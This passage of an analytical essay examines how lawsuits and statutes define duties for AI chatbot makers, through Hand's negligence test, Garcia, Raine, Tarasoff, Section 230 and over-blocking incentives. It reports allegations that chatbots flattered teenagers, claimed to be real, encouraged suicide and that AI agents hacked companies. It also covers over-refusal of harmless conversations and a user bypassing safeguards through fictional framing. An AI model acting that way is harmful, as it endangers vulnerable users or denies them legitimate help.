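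The states and OpenAI disagree about whether some harm is acceptable. Altman told *Politico* that the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, quoted him at the press conference and answered that "we refuse to accept that". Her refusal is understandable from someone speaking for families, but as a legal standard it would prohibit every chatbot tested so far, and every car. A court will have to accept some failures, and it would help developers if the states proposed a numerical limit.

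The October suits also cover much besides conversation. They accuse OpenAI of creating AI agents that hacked other companies, and Idaho warns of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". California sued in mid-November, and Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) says that case is about deceptive safety claims and models that could put the public at risk. These matters may be serious, but a judge who spends most of a trial on hacking will have less time to consider whether a chatbot should tell a 14-year-old that it missed her.

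Oregon sued OpenAI on 17 November. *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI* (Duncan, 2026), a release from the state's Department of Justice, puts the claim at $2.035 billion. Oregon alleges that OpenAI misled parents about ChatGPT's safety and that the chatbot's human-like design draws children into emotional dependence. This is the accusation against OpenAI closest to Kate Chaney's amendment in Australia, but Oregon is trying to address the harm without a statute that names it.

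### What the remedies would change

Fines and damages punish a company without specifying what it should do next. Other remedies can keep children from using the chatbot, change the company's process, or change what the chatbot says. The table sorts the specific remedies that regulators have ordered or states have requested in these cases.

| Case | Remedy | Status | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, Replika | Stop using Italian users' data | Ordered in 2023 | Keeps children out, by keeping everyone out |
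| Florida, OpenAI | Notify parents, obtain consent and meet other conditions before collecting data from children under 13 | Requested | Changes a process |
| Florida, OpenAI | Stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn of them | Requested | Changes a process |
| October suits, OpenAI | Delete user data | Requested | Changes a process |
| October suits, OpenAI | Restrict the testing of advanced models | Requested | Changes a process |

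One remedy excludes children, four change a process, and none directly changes what the chatbot says. The ICO's proposed order against Snap over My AI would have been a fifth process change. Radar Digital's *Eight U.S. states sue OpenAI over ChatGPT risks* (2026) reports the two October requests but doesn't make clear whether every state wants both.

The count leaves out requests too general to sort. Kentucky wants Character.AI to change its practices, and the October states want OpenAI to obey their consumer laws. Scripps News' *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children* (2026) adds that the October states want "court-ordered safeguards", which could affect ChatGPT's replies. Florida wants an order banning all the unfair practices alleged in its complaint, including promoting self-harm and pretending to have feelings. If a court granted that in full, the order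 would regulate what ChatGPT says, but OpenAI would still have to work out which sentences it allowed.

This pattern has good practical reasons. An official can check in a day whether a consent form exists, but checking whether a chatbot has stopped flattering people takes thousands of conversations and an agreed definition of flattery. An American court that forbade particular statements would also have to consider whether the First Amendment protects them.

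The states complain mostly about what ChatGPT said to people, but the only remedies they request in detail are better paperwork, warnings and data handling. If Florida won only its two specific orders, a 15-year-old would see a clearer warning but could still have the same conversation with ChatGPT.

Courts generally expect an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what it forbids, so a judge who agreed with Florida about flattery would have to write an injunction more exact than the complaint. It would bind only OpenAI, but it could be the most valuable result of all these cases because other developers could read it.

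### What a developer can learn from these cases

Even without a new statute, a six-person company that makes a companion app can reasonably conclude from these cases that it should check ages, get parents' consent before collecting data from children under 13, and advertise only safety features it has tested. It can also conclude that its characters shouldn't claim to be conscious or tell teenagers to keep secrets from their parents.

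The company won't learn whether its characters may remember a 16-year-old's quarrels, how warm they may be, or how many missed hints of suicide a court would excuse. Courts could also give it conflicting answers, since each state is suing in its own courts under its own laws. A judge in Kansas might order OpenAI to turn memory off for minors, while one in Arizona might expect ChatGPT to remember that a child had mentioned self-harm. Adam's Law addresses that conflict by letting a chatbot remember safety information, but a judge deciding a single case may not think to make that exception.

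Most of the detail may come from settlements. In August 2026, Meta agreed to stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram as part of an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state. The terms bound only Meta, which quickly urged its competitors to adopt similar measures. OpenAI now says it wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company".

A settlement can be far more specific than a judgment, and other companies may follow it much as they would a code. But one very large company negotiates it, with its own product and budget in mind. A rule that OpenAI can meet by assigning 50 engineers could put a small competitor out of business. The competitor will have had no chance to object, whereas a legislature or regulator would have held a consultation.

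How states pay for these cases may also matter. *Retention of Special Counsel* (April 2026), from the Iowa Attorney General's Office, asked permission to hire a private law firm to investigate OpenAI and recommended a contingent fee, so the firm's pay would depend on the result. This arrangement lets a small state take on a rich company. It may also give the lawyers more reason to seek a large payment than to seek a carefully written rule about flattery, though the attorney general can insist on both.

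### Making rules after the event

Companies can fairly object that the states are punishing them for breaking rules nobody had written. Kaplow's account of standards describes this problem, in which a court decides what the standard requires only after the company has acted. The size of the possible penalties strengthens the objection. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each willful violation, which includes any violation where the company should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. The state alleges that tens of thousands of Floridians under 13 use ChatGPT. If each of 20,000 such children counted as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $200 million. If each child had 50 conversations and every conversation counted as a violation, it would be $10 billion.

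Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, defends state action by arguing that Congress has deliberated for more than a year while people were being hurt, and that attorneys general can act quickly. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* argues that "No law has an AI exemption", so companies were always subject to consumer protection and privacy law. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* observes that states are using such laws to define what AI companies owe their users.

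Companies also had warnings. Before the suits, a large bipartisan group of attorneys general wrote to AI companies about harm to children and promised to use every legal tool available, according to the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG). Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird spoke of "putting the A.I. giants on notice" in another joint letter, according to her office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children*. After such letters, no large company could be surprised that the states would sue, though expecting a lawsuit is different from knowing what to build.

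The objection is weak against the deception claims, because a company knows what it is promising, and against the data claims, because Congress passed the children's privacy law in 1998. It is much stronger against claims that a chatbot was too agreeable or too human, at least for a company's early products, but it weakens over time. In April 2025 OpenAI publicly admitted that an update to its GPT-4o model had made replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". After that, OpenAI could hardly argue that nobody had foreseen the problem with flattery.

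Another problem with acting afterwards is that the product keeps changing. Fortune notes that all the October allegations may concern events before August, when OpenAI introduced its version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states reply that it is far from clear that the new version is any safer, and the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests give some support to that view. But if a court rules in 2028 on how GPT-4o responded to people in 2025, developers will have to guess how the ruling applies to models several generations newer.

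The states could reduce the unfairness by seeking different remedies for different claims. They could seek penalties where a company broke a promise or a data rule, since it had fair notice of both. For claims about flattery, memory and persona, they could first seek an order that sets out the required behavior and a way to test it, and seek penalties only if the company disobeys. OpenAI would escape some punishment it may deserve, but every other developer could read the order's requirements before building its next model.

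## Foreseeable harm in tort law

Families began suing chatbot companies before the states did, and they rely on a much older body of law, tort law, which lets an injured person claim compensation from whoever wrongfully caused the injury. The law firm Baker McKenzie says these families usually combine negligence claims with product liability claims, which concern defective goods. For either claim, a court may have to decide what the company should have done differently, and other developers can learn from its decision.

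### Learned Hand's barge

In January 1944, a barge called the Anna C broke loose in New York Harbor, hit a tanker and sank with its cargo of flour. The attendant had gone ashore 21 hours earlier, so nobody was on board to notice the leak. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly responsible for the loss.

Under Hand's test, the owner was negligent if the burden of a precaution (B) was less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss it would cause (L). If a barge has a 1 in 100 chance of sinking and the loss would be $50,000, the expected loss is $500, and the owner should pay for any precaution that would prevent the sinking and costs less than $500.

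Hand applied his formula without figures. He observed that the harbor was crowded with wartime traffic and that tugs were constantly moving barges. He concluded that the owner should have kept an attendant aboard during daylight working hours, unless the attendant had a good excuse for being away. This conclusion is almost a rule, and any other barge owner in New York could have followed it the next day. When the process works well, courts make a general duty of care specific in this way, but in this case it took a sinking and three years of litigation.

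### A safeguard for 10 million users

Hand's test works the same way for a chatbot. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot has 10 million users and conversations with it lead to 30 serious injuries a year. A safeguard would cut that to 10, preventing 20 injuries. If a court valued preventing each injury at $5 million, the safeguard would be worth $100 million a year.

The safeguard's burden includes the $15 million a year it costs to run and the 10 million useful conversations it wrongly interrupts each year, an average of one per user.

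| Assumed cost of one interruption | Total yearly burden | Does Hand's test require the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $25 million | Yes |
| $8.50 | $100 million | The two sides are equal |
| $20 | $215 million | No |

The answer depends almost entirely on how much each interruption costs the user, which nobody knows. A helpline notice that a user can dismiss in two seconds probably costs a few cents, but software that ends a widow's conversation about her husband may cost her much more. The company can therefore reduce the burden by making each interruption gentler, even if it can't make the software more accurate.

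Hand's test can also show when a further precaution isn't required. Suppose a more sensitive version would prevent two further injuries, together valued at $10 million, but would interrupt another 10 million conversations and cost another $2 million to run. At $1 per interruption, the extra burden is $12 million, so the test doesn't require the upgrade. The September draft of Australia's duty of care probably would have required it, because $12 million is not grossly disproportionate to $10 million.

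The company would struggle to find out whether the safeguard works. If it gave the safeguard to a random million users and compared them with another million, it would expect about one injury in the first group and three in the second. That difference could easily be chance. Splitting all 10 million users in half would give better evidence, with about 5 expected injuries against 15, but it would leave five million people without the safeguard for a year. A company running a companion app with 100,000 users would expect one serious injury every three or four years, so it could learn almost nothing from its own record.

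For that small app, the safeguard would prevent only one injury every five years, a benefit worth $1 million a year. Hand's test wouldn't require the company to spend $15 million a year on its own system, but would probably require it to license one for $200,000. A small company's obligations to its users may therefore depend on whether someone else sells the safeguard.

Companies also have a reason not to write such calculations down. In 1978 a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages against Ford after hearing that it had rejected inexpensive changes to the fuel system of the Pinto, a small car. The judge reduced the award to $3.5 million. Under Hand's test, companies should weigh injuries against the cost of preventing them, but jurors may be appalled by a memo in which a company did so. The written risk assessments that Australia and California now require could become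 evidence in the same way.

### When a design is defective

The jury judges the company's conduct in a negligence case and the product itself in a product liability case. Under strict liability, a company may have to pay even if it was careful. Many American courts use a risk-utility test, under which a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. The claimant usually has to describe a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the danger without making the product much more expensive or less useful.

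California's version helps claimants more. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a case about a loader that tipped over, the state's Supreme Court held that once a claimant shows the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This could matter a great deal for chatbots, because the company has the test results, internal warnings and records of other users' conversations, while a family may have only what is on one phone.

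A family's lawyer could offer a competitor's chatbot as the alternative design. For example, Claude Opus 5 did far better than GPT-5.5 when Peart and colleagues tested their responses to scattered signs of distress. That is fairly good evidence that a developer could have done better in 2026, at least with the underlying model, but poor evidence about what was possible in 2024.

These advantages depend on ChatGPT being a product. According to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), OpenAI argues in court that ChatGPT is a service, which would put it beyond the stricter rules of product liability. But OpenAI would still face negligence claims, since service providers must also take reasonable care.

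In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their platforms, in a case brought by a young woman who had used them since childhood. The verdict suggests that jurors will accept that a product's design can injure someone even if the harm happens gradually and through a screen. However, the jurors only had to decide whether the companies had been negligent, not describe a feed that would have been safe enough. Chatbot developers can therefore learn from the verdict that design carries a risk of liability, but not how to avoid it.

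### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The best-known American ruling on a companion chatbot concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who began using Character.AI in April 2023. He spent most of his time on the app with characters based on *Game of Thrones*. He withdrew from his family, left his basketball team and came to believe he was in love with one of the characters. A therapist who didn't know about the app blamed social media. In February 2024 he told the character he could "come home" to her. The character's reply urged him to do so, and he took his own life moments later.

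These facts come from the complaint by his mother, Megan Garcia. The *Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, issued that May, treats them as true because the defendants had asked the judge to dismiss the case before anyone had tested the evidence. The judge therefore decided only which claims could continue.

| Claim | Reason for the decision | Result |
|---|---|---|
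| Design defect | Garcia objected to the app's design as well as to what the characters said | Allowed for the design only |
| Negligence | The company released an app with foreseeable risks that it could control | Allowed |
| Failure to warn | Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app had she known the dangers | Allowed |
| Deceptive practices | Characters insisted that they were real people | Allowed |
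| Negligence per se | Neither side properly argued whether the chats broke a Florida law on sexual conduct online | Allowed |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Nobody touched the boy, and the conduct was not aimed at his mother | Dismissed |

On the design claim, the judge noted that courts generally don't treat ideas, words or images as products, and that they disagree about whether social media platforms are products. In 2023 a California state judge found Facebook more like a service, while a federal judge in the same state compared alleged defects in separate features of several platforms to defects in physical goods. The Florida judge took an approach similar to the federal judge's, treating Character.AI as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from "ideas or expressions within the app".

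The judge's examples of design included the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to report problems, users' inability to exclude indecent content, and the characters' human mannerisms. The first three concern ordinary software features, but the mannerisms Garcia complained about, stuttering and writing "uhm", are words the model produced. If a stutter is part of the design, a declaration of love might be too. The line between design and expression is hard to draw, and the ruling doesn't settle where it falls.

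Against the negligence claim, the company argued that it had no special relationship with Sewell that would oblige it to prevent his suicide. The judge agreed that Garcia had cited no authority for basing such a relationship on the company's control of its app. But Florida also recognises a duty whenever someone's activity creates "a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" and they can control that risk. The company allegedly knew the risks and released the app anyway, so it had a duty to lessen them or ensure that others took sufficient precautions.

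Other courts could readily adopt this reasoning because it doesn't depend on treating a chatbot as a therapist or a friend. But it gives developers no standard more specific than "sufficient precautions". Sewell's last messages show how vague that phrase is. "Come home" doesn't mention death, so a filter that detected only explicit statements would have missed it. The same filter would miss the 15-year-old's message in the invented case.

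The judge also allowed claims against Google, which had allegedly supplied technology and computing power tailored to Character.AI's needs. A company that supplies a component may be liable if it takes a substantial part in building that component into a defective product. A laboratory that sells every customer the same access to its model would have a better defense than one that helps a companion app tune it. According to *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, the judge couldn't consider at this stage what Google had done to correct the problems its employees had raised in 2021. A trial could have produced that evidence. But in January 2026, as Peart and colleagues note, the two companies settled with several families who had sued them after teenagers took their own lives.

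### Raine v. OpenAI and the cases in San Francisco

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in August 2025. *Raine v. OpenAI*, a summary by the law firm Tyson & Mendes, says they allege that their 16-year-old son began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and that it later encouraged him to harm himself and told him how. *AI Companion Chatbot & Mental Health App Liability*, an anonymous guide to such lawsuits published by AI Standard of Care, reports allegations that OpenAI's own monitoring recorded 213 mentions of suicide and that ChatGPT raised the subject about six times as often as Adam did.

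The parents also allege that in May 2024 OpenAI removed a safeguard that automatically ended conversations about suicidal thoughts. If they can prove it, OpenAI could hardly argue that the alternative design was impossible or too expensive, because it had already built one. It could still argue that removing the safeguard was an improvement, because ending the conversation may leave a suicidal teenager with nobody to talk to. A jury would then have to decide whether a chatbot should continue or end such a conversation, which is one of the questions that the statutes don't answer.

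The case is still in its early stages. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that in February the San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases so that one judge could handle them together. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) includes Raine in the proceeding. By 1 December, Judge Ethan Schulman had 33 cases before him, and the two sides were still disputing whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. More cases are likely to join. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the lawyers behind four suits filed on 14 October expect those suits to be added.

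Coordination should make the law clearer, because a single ruling on that dispute would apply to all 33 cases, and a California appeal court could make it precedent. But not every case is coordinated. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge let a suit continue alongside a similar case in state court. The suit alleges that ChatGPT fed a mentally ill man's delusions before he killed someone and then himself. The ruling is purely procedural, but two courts may now decide what OpenAI should have done for the same man. The states' suits involve still more judges.

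### A therapist's duty to protect others

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student in Berkeley, told a psychologist at the university's health service that he intended to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police briefly detained Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and two months later he killed her.

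In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or under the standards of the profession should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone else must use reasonable care to protect that person. Depending on the circumstances, the therapist might warn the victim, call the police or take other steps. People ordinarily have no duty to control what others do, but the court made an exception because of the special relationship between therapist and patient.

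The duty was vague enough to worry therapists, and in 1985 California's legislature narrowed it. A therapist is now liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim, and can discharge the duty by making reasonable efforts to notify the victim and the police. The legislature in effect turned a standard that a court had written after a death into something close to a rule.

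Unlike a therapist, a chatbot company has no professional relationship with its users, no license to lose and no agreed professional standard for judging danger. It may not know a user's name or what country they are in. But it may know far more than a therapist does about what the user has been thinking. A therapist hears what a patient chooses to disclose in an hour a week, while a chatbot may receive messages at any hour for months, and the company can search them.

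In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), parents sued the pastors who had counselled their son before he died by suicide. The Supreme Court of California held that the pastors, who were not therapists, had no duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. It worried that such a duty might discourage people from seeking help, for fear that what they said in private could get them committed to a hospital. A chatbot seems closer to a pastor than to a psychiatrist, and many of its users probably talk to it because they think nobody else will find out.

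However, nobody alleged that the pastors had sold the young man a product that made him worse. A family that claims a chatbot encouraged someone's despair doesn't need Tarasoff, because the company's own product helped create the danger, as in Garcia. The family probably does need something like Tarasoff, and has a weaker case, if the chatbot only failed to act on what a user told it.

Real cases often involve both kinds of complaint. The San Francisco Focal describes a suit over Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. The suit alleges that ChatGPT romanticised the deaths of ancient philosophers, which would have made the danger worse. It also alleges that he asked the chatbot whether he should kill himself, and weeks later asked for help scheduling posts to appear after his death, and that ChatGPT helped him without alerting anyone. A company required to respond to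 warnings this explicit could probably define them fairly precisely.

Threats against other people are a harder case. OpenAI is asking a Florida court to dismiss a suit over the shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it couldn't have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). Suppose that 10 of a chatbot's 10 million users will attack someone this year. Software that detected nine of them and wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 other users would produce about 10,000 false alarms, including many about novelists. If the company reported every alarm, the police would receive more than 1,000 mistaken reports for each correct one.

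The company's position changes once a potential victim comes forward. Edelson PC's *Ex Parte Application for TRO and OSC re Preliminary Injunction* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT fuelled the delusions of a man who stalked and harassed his former girlfriend for months. OpenAI said that it suspended his account on 8 April, when it first learned of the situation. A judge then ordered it to keep the account locked until 6 May and to hand over his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The order was temporary, and the judge did not find OpenAI negligent. But the victim was known, the precaution placed almost no burden on OpenAI, and the order was specific enough for an engineer to carry out in a minute. A Tarasoff duty limited to cases like this would be quite workable.

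### Suicide and misuse as defenses

Courts traditionally treated suicide as an intervening cause, a later act that breaks the link between the defendant's carelessness and the death. They reasoned that the person had chosen to die, so nobody else was responsible. They made exceptions where the defendant had custody of the person, as a hospital or jail does, or had caused the mental illness that led to the death.

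Many courts now put less weight on the label and ask whether the death was the kind of harm that made the defendant's conduct careless. If a pharmacist carelessly gives a suicidal patient a dangerous quantity of pills, the patient's suicide is the harm the pharmacist should have guarded against. A company that runs software to detect suicidal users will find it hard to argue that a suicide was unforeseeable. California's SB 243 makes that argument even harder because it requires companies to plan for that risk.

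Families still have to prove that the chatbot made a difference to the outcome. According to AI Standard of Care, OpenAI says that Adam Raine had thought about suicide for years, had looked for advice elsewhere, including on a suicide forum, and had received more than 100 suggestions from ChatGPT to contact crisis services. This argument is serious because some people who talk to a chatbot about suicide would have died anyway. But the referrals also show that the software repeatedly detected the danger. If ChatGPT then kept responding harmfully, as the family alleges, they help to prove what OpenAI knew.

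OpenAI also argues that Adam misused ChatGPT. Its terms prohibit using the service for suicide or self-harm, and he allegedly got around its safeguards by pretending that his questions were about a fictional character. Misuse can defeat a product liability claim, but usually only if the manufacturer couldn't reasonably have expected it. Carmakers, for example, have to plan for crashes even though crashing isn't an intended use of a car. Teenagers talking about themselves through an invented character are about as predictable as crashes, particularly on an app that sells role play. The terms of use are an even weaker defense, because a person in despair doesn't consult them.

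Juries in many states can also divide the blame and reduce the damages accordingly. This could be fairer than holding either the company or the teenager wholly responsible. But a finding that a company was 30 percent at fault doesn't identify which precaution it should have taken.

### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. This is why a social network usually isn't liable for a user's post. Peart and colleagues note that, by October 2025, no court had ruled on whether Section 230 covers AI-generated text.

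OpenAI relies on Section 230 in Raine. The statute treats anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating information as its provider, and a company whose model composes a new sentence seems to be responsible for at least part of it. The best argument that Section 230 protects the company is that others supplied all of the model's raw material, since it learned from other people's writing and responds to what the user typed. That argument is probably too broad, because it also describes most human authors. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content might fall outside the protection, but his remark isn't binding.

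The defense may be stronger for apps where users write the characters. If someone creates a character described as encouraging self-harm, the company could argue that the harmful idea came from that user. But the description might be three lines long, and the company's model writes all of the character's replies. Garcia alleged that even custom characters on Character.AI depended mainly on the company's programming and training data.

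### Is a chatbot's output speech?

The First Amendment could protect companies more broadly. For decades, American courts have rejected claims that a film, a song or a game caused someone's death, partly because artists and publishers would stay silent for fear of liability. Character Technologies argued that the same reasoning protected its chatbot characters.

The judge accepted that the company could defend its users' right to receive speech. She then asked whether the chatbot's output was speech. Video games are protected because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, and she thought the company had said that chatbots resemble games without explaining how. She also drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a person makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves decisions to an AI system. The judge was "not prepared" to hold that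 the output was speech "at this stage", but she did not hold that it wasn't.

FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.*, a case summary from a free-speech group, calls this analysis cursory. The criticism has some force. A companion character has a personality, a voice and often a plot, and many users value what it writes for the same reasons they value novels. It would be odd if the government could freely punish a company because its chatbot criticised a politician.

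Calling a chatbot's output speech wouldn't make the company immune from liability. The law already holds people liable for some speech, such as fraud and threats, and a person who talks someone into suicide may be guilty of a crime. A court could protect what a chatbot says about politics or philosophy and still allow a claim that it had urged a particular child to commit suicide. Claims about missing age checks or endless sessions would probably survive even if the output were protected, because they don't depend on what the chatbot said.

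The same defense has come up over the Florida State University shooting, where a victim's widow argues that the First Amendment doesn't shield OpenAI's conduct (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). If courts eventually treat chatbot output as fully protected speech, they will push families towards claims about timers, settings and warnings, just as the ruling on California's design code pushes legislators towards rules about them. Much of what harms people would then be beyond the reach of both lawsuits and legislation.

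### When breaking a statute counts as negligence

Statutes can supply the detail that negligence law lacks. Under the doctrine of negligence per se, a court treats the violation of a safety law as negligence, so the jury doesn't have to decide what a reasonable company would have done. The claimant must show that the law was meant to protect people like them from the kind of harm they suffered, and that the violation caused it. In California, a company that violates such a law is presumed negligent unless it shows that it did what a sensible person trying to obey the law would have done. Some states treat a violation only as evidence of negligence.

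Suppose a teenager in California writes explicitly about suicide, and a companion app never shows the crisis line that SB 243 requires. The family can rely on the statute to show that the company was careless, but must still prove that the notice might have changed what happened. That is difficult if the teenager had closed similar notices on other apps. Omitting the three-hour reminder also breaks the statute, but hardly anyone could prove that a reminder would have prevented a death.

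The doctrine works well only for requirements that are true rules. If a statute requires "reasonable measures" to stop a chatbot from flattering children, the jury has to decide what was reasonable before it can find a violation, just as it would without the statute. The requirements for most of the 14 behaviors in Adam's Law have this form. They will still influence juries, because once the legislature has named romantic messages to children, a company can't easily claim that nobody thought they were risky.

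Garcia's claim of negligence per se shows the problem with using older laws. The Florida statute prohibits a person from intentionally simulating sexual activity online in front of a child under 16. A company may not intend what its model writes, and writing "she kissed you" may not simulate an act in the sense the legislature meant. The judge let the claim continue because neither side had argued the point in any detail.

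Obeying a statute usually doesn't protect a company from a negligence claim. Courts treat safety laws as a minimum, and SB 243 expressly adds its duties to those under other law. The Sacramento app whose character talked a teenager out of calling a helpline may have complied with SB 243, but a jury could still find its operator negligent. Some states give more credit for compliance. Florida presumes that a product isn't defective if it met the government safety rules aimed at the harm in question, although a claimant can rebut that presumption.

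Copying competitors doesn't protect a company either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm they would have avoided with working radios, which few tugs carried at the time. Hand held that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution, and that the courts must decide what care requires. The maker of a companion app therefore can't excuse its product's poor test results by showing that Replika and Character.AI do badly in the same tests.

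This is fair to users, but it removes much of the certainty that a detailed statute was meant to give developers. A safe harbor limited to particular tasks, such as displaying a crisis line, would restore some of that certainty if it also applied to negligence claims.

### What settlements leave unsaid

Nonnecke writes that lawsuits help clarify how negligence and product liability apply to chatbots. That is true when a court reaches a decision, but the January 2026 settlement ended Garcia's case before a jury could decide which of Character.AI's features were defective, whether a better design existed, or how much the app had contributed to Sewell's death. The settlement also ended any chance of an appeal court reviewing the ruling on speech. As FIRE notes, a defendant in federal court has no automatic right to appeal immediately when a judge refuses to dismiss a case.

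All that remains is one trial judge's opinion on unproven allegations. Other judges may find it persuasive, but they don't have to follow it. It falls well short of the anonymous guide's claim that courts have ruled that AI chatbots "are products subject to strict liability".

A settlement also doesn't show that the company was careless. Companies settle weak claims as well as strong ones, because trials are expensive and a grieving mother makes a sympathetic witness. Even if a developer learned how much Character.AI and Google had paid, it would have a rough idea of L in Hand's formula but would know nothing more about B, because the amount doesn't show which precaution would have avoided the lawsuit.

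Settlements may also distort the precedents that courts do set. Marc Galanter, a legal scholar, argued in 1974 that organisations that are sued often can settle the cases likely to set a precedent against them and fight the ones they expect to win. A chatbot company might settle with the family of a 14-year-old whose chats are horrifying, and go to trial against an adult with a long history of illness who had ignored dozens of warnings. Later courts would then rely mostly on precedents from cases in which the company looked best.

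Families have good reasons to settle. They get money sooner, avoid years of litigation, and don't have to hear lawyers read their child's messages in public. No one should expect them to refuse to settle so that engineers can have clearer instructions. But as a condition of settling, a family with a strong case could also ask the company to publish how its chatbot responded to warnings, what it has changed since, and how often the new version fails.

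## Whether vague duties push firms to block too much

If a chatbot handles a suicidal teenager badly, the company may face a lawsuit, a fine and bad publicity, but it will probably never hear about a lonely teenager whom the chatbot refused to talk to and would have helped. Critics of broad duties think this imbalance makes over-blocking predictable. A company that can't tell in advance what a regulator will call reasonable can protect itself by stopping every doubtful conversation, even if most of them are harmless.

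Ambrose argues against duties of care in American bills, predicting that services will "overcorrect" and make it harder for minors, and perhaps everyone, to get help with mental health, eating disorders and sexuality. Mallesons similarly worried that Australia's September draft might lead companies to suppress material that would never have caused the harms the law was aimed at.

### When blocking pays

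Suppose that wrongly blocking a harmless conversation costs a company C, that missing a harmful one costs it L, and that the company puts the probability of harm at p. Letting the conversation continue has an expected cost of pL, and blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p)C. The company saves money by blocking whenever p is greater than C/(C + L).

If C is 1 and L is 9, the company blocks any conversation with more than a 10 percent chance of harm. If L rises to 99, the threshold falls to 1 percent, and the company blocks a conversation it thinks is 98 percent likely to be harmless.

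A vague law lowers the threshold by making L larger for careful companies. Suppose a missed harm costs 9 in bad publicity whatever the law is, and another 90 if a court finds that the company breached its duty. A company that knows its precautions satisfy the law would lose only the 9, so its threshold is 10 percent. If it thinks a court is as likely as not to find the same precautions inadequate, they protect it much less. Its expected loss is then 54, and its threshold falls to about 1.8 percent.

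This is a good argument, but it omits what the company earns from conversation. A companion app sells long conversations, so each one it blocks may lose it a subscriber. Its C could be high enough that it would block too little without legal pressure. Weiner (2026), in *Kids’ AI Chatbot Legislation Must Treat Both the Causes and Symptoms*, argues that large civil penalties for injuring children are critical to changing companies' business models. A general-purpose assistant has less to lose, because a user it turns away from a sad conversation will probably still come back for help with a spreadsheet. The critics' prediction therefore fits assistants better than companion apps.

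A low threshold isn't necessarily wrong, either. When the possible harm is a death, most people would want a company to act on a small probability. But the formula counts a blocked conversation as a harm avoided, even though closing the chat may end the company's liability and leave the teenager in as much danger as before.

### Rare harms and false alarms

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. This is a share of users, not of interactions as Fraser and colleagues describe it. The share of messages with explicit or implicit signs was 0.05 percent. OpenAI warned that its estimates might change materially as its methods improved, and they are now more than a year old.

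Suppose an assistant has a million users, of whom 1,500 (0.15 percent) are at risk. Its detector flags 95 percent of the people at risk (its sensitivity) and does not flag 95 percent of everyone else (its specificity).

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,425 | 49,925 | 51,350 |
| Not flagged | 75 | 948,575 | 948,650 |

About one flagged user in 36, or 2.8 percent, is actually at risk. A company with a threshold of 10 percent wouldn't block anyone based on this detector alone, while a company with a threshold of 1 percent would block all 51,350 flagged users. If C is 1, a company starts blocking when L passes about 35, so a moderate change in the law could take it from blocking nobody to blocking one user in 20.

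If specificity rose to 99.5 percent, false alarms would fall from 49,925 to about 4,990, and more than a fifth of the flagged users would be at risk. But OpenAI acknowledges that a system has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of dangerous conversations. The estimate also covers only explicit signs. To catch the hypothetical 15-year-old, who writes only that they no longer want to be here, a company would have to make its detector more sensitive to ambiguous messages, and it would then flag many more people who only mean that they are tired of their school or town.

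Human reviewers can't easily sort out the mistakes. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million in February, and the Youth AI Safety Institute cites a claim of more than a billion by September. With a billion users, the same detector would flag about 51 million people a week. If a reviewer spent two minutes on each, OpenAI would need roughly 43,000 full-time reviewers. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it already has. Software will therefore make most of these decisions alone, and what it does after a flag matters more than the number of flags. Showing a helpline to 50,000 people who didn't need it is a minor nuisance, but ending their conversations would be more serious.

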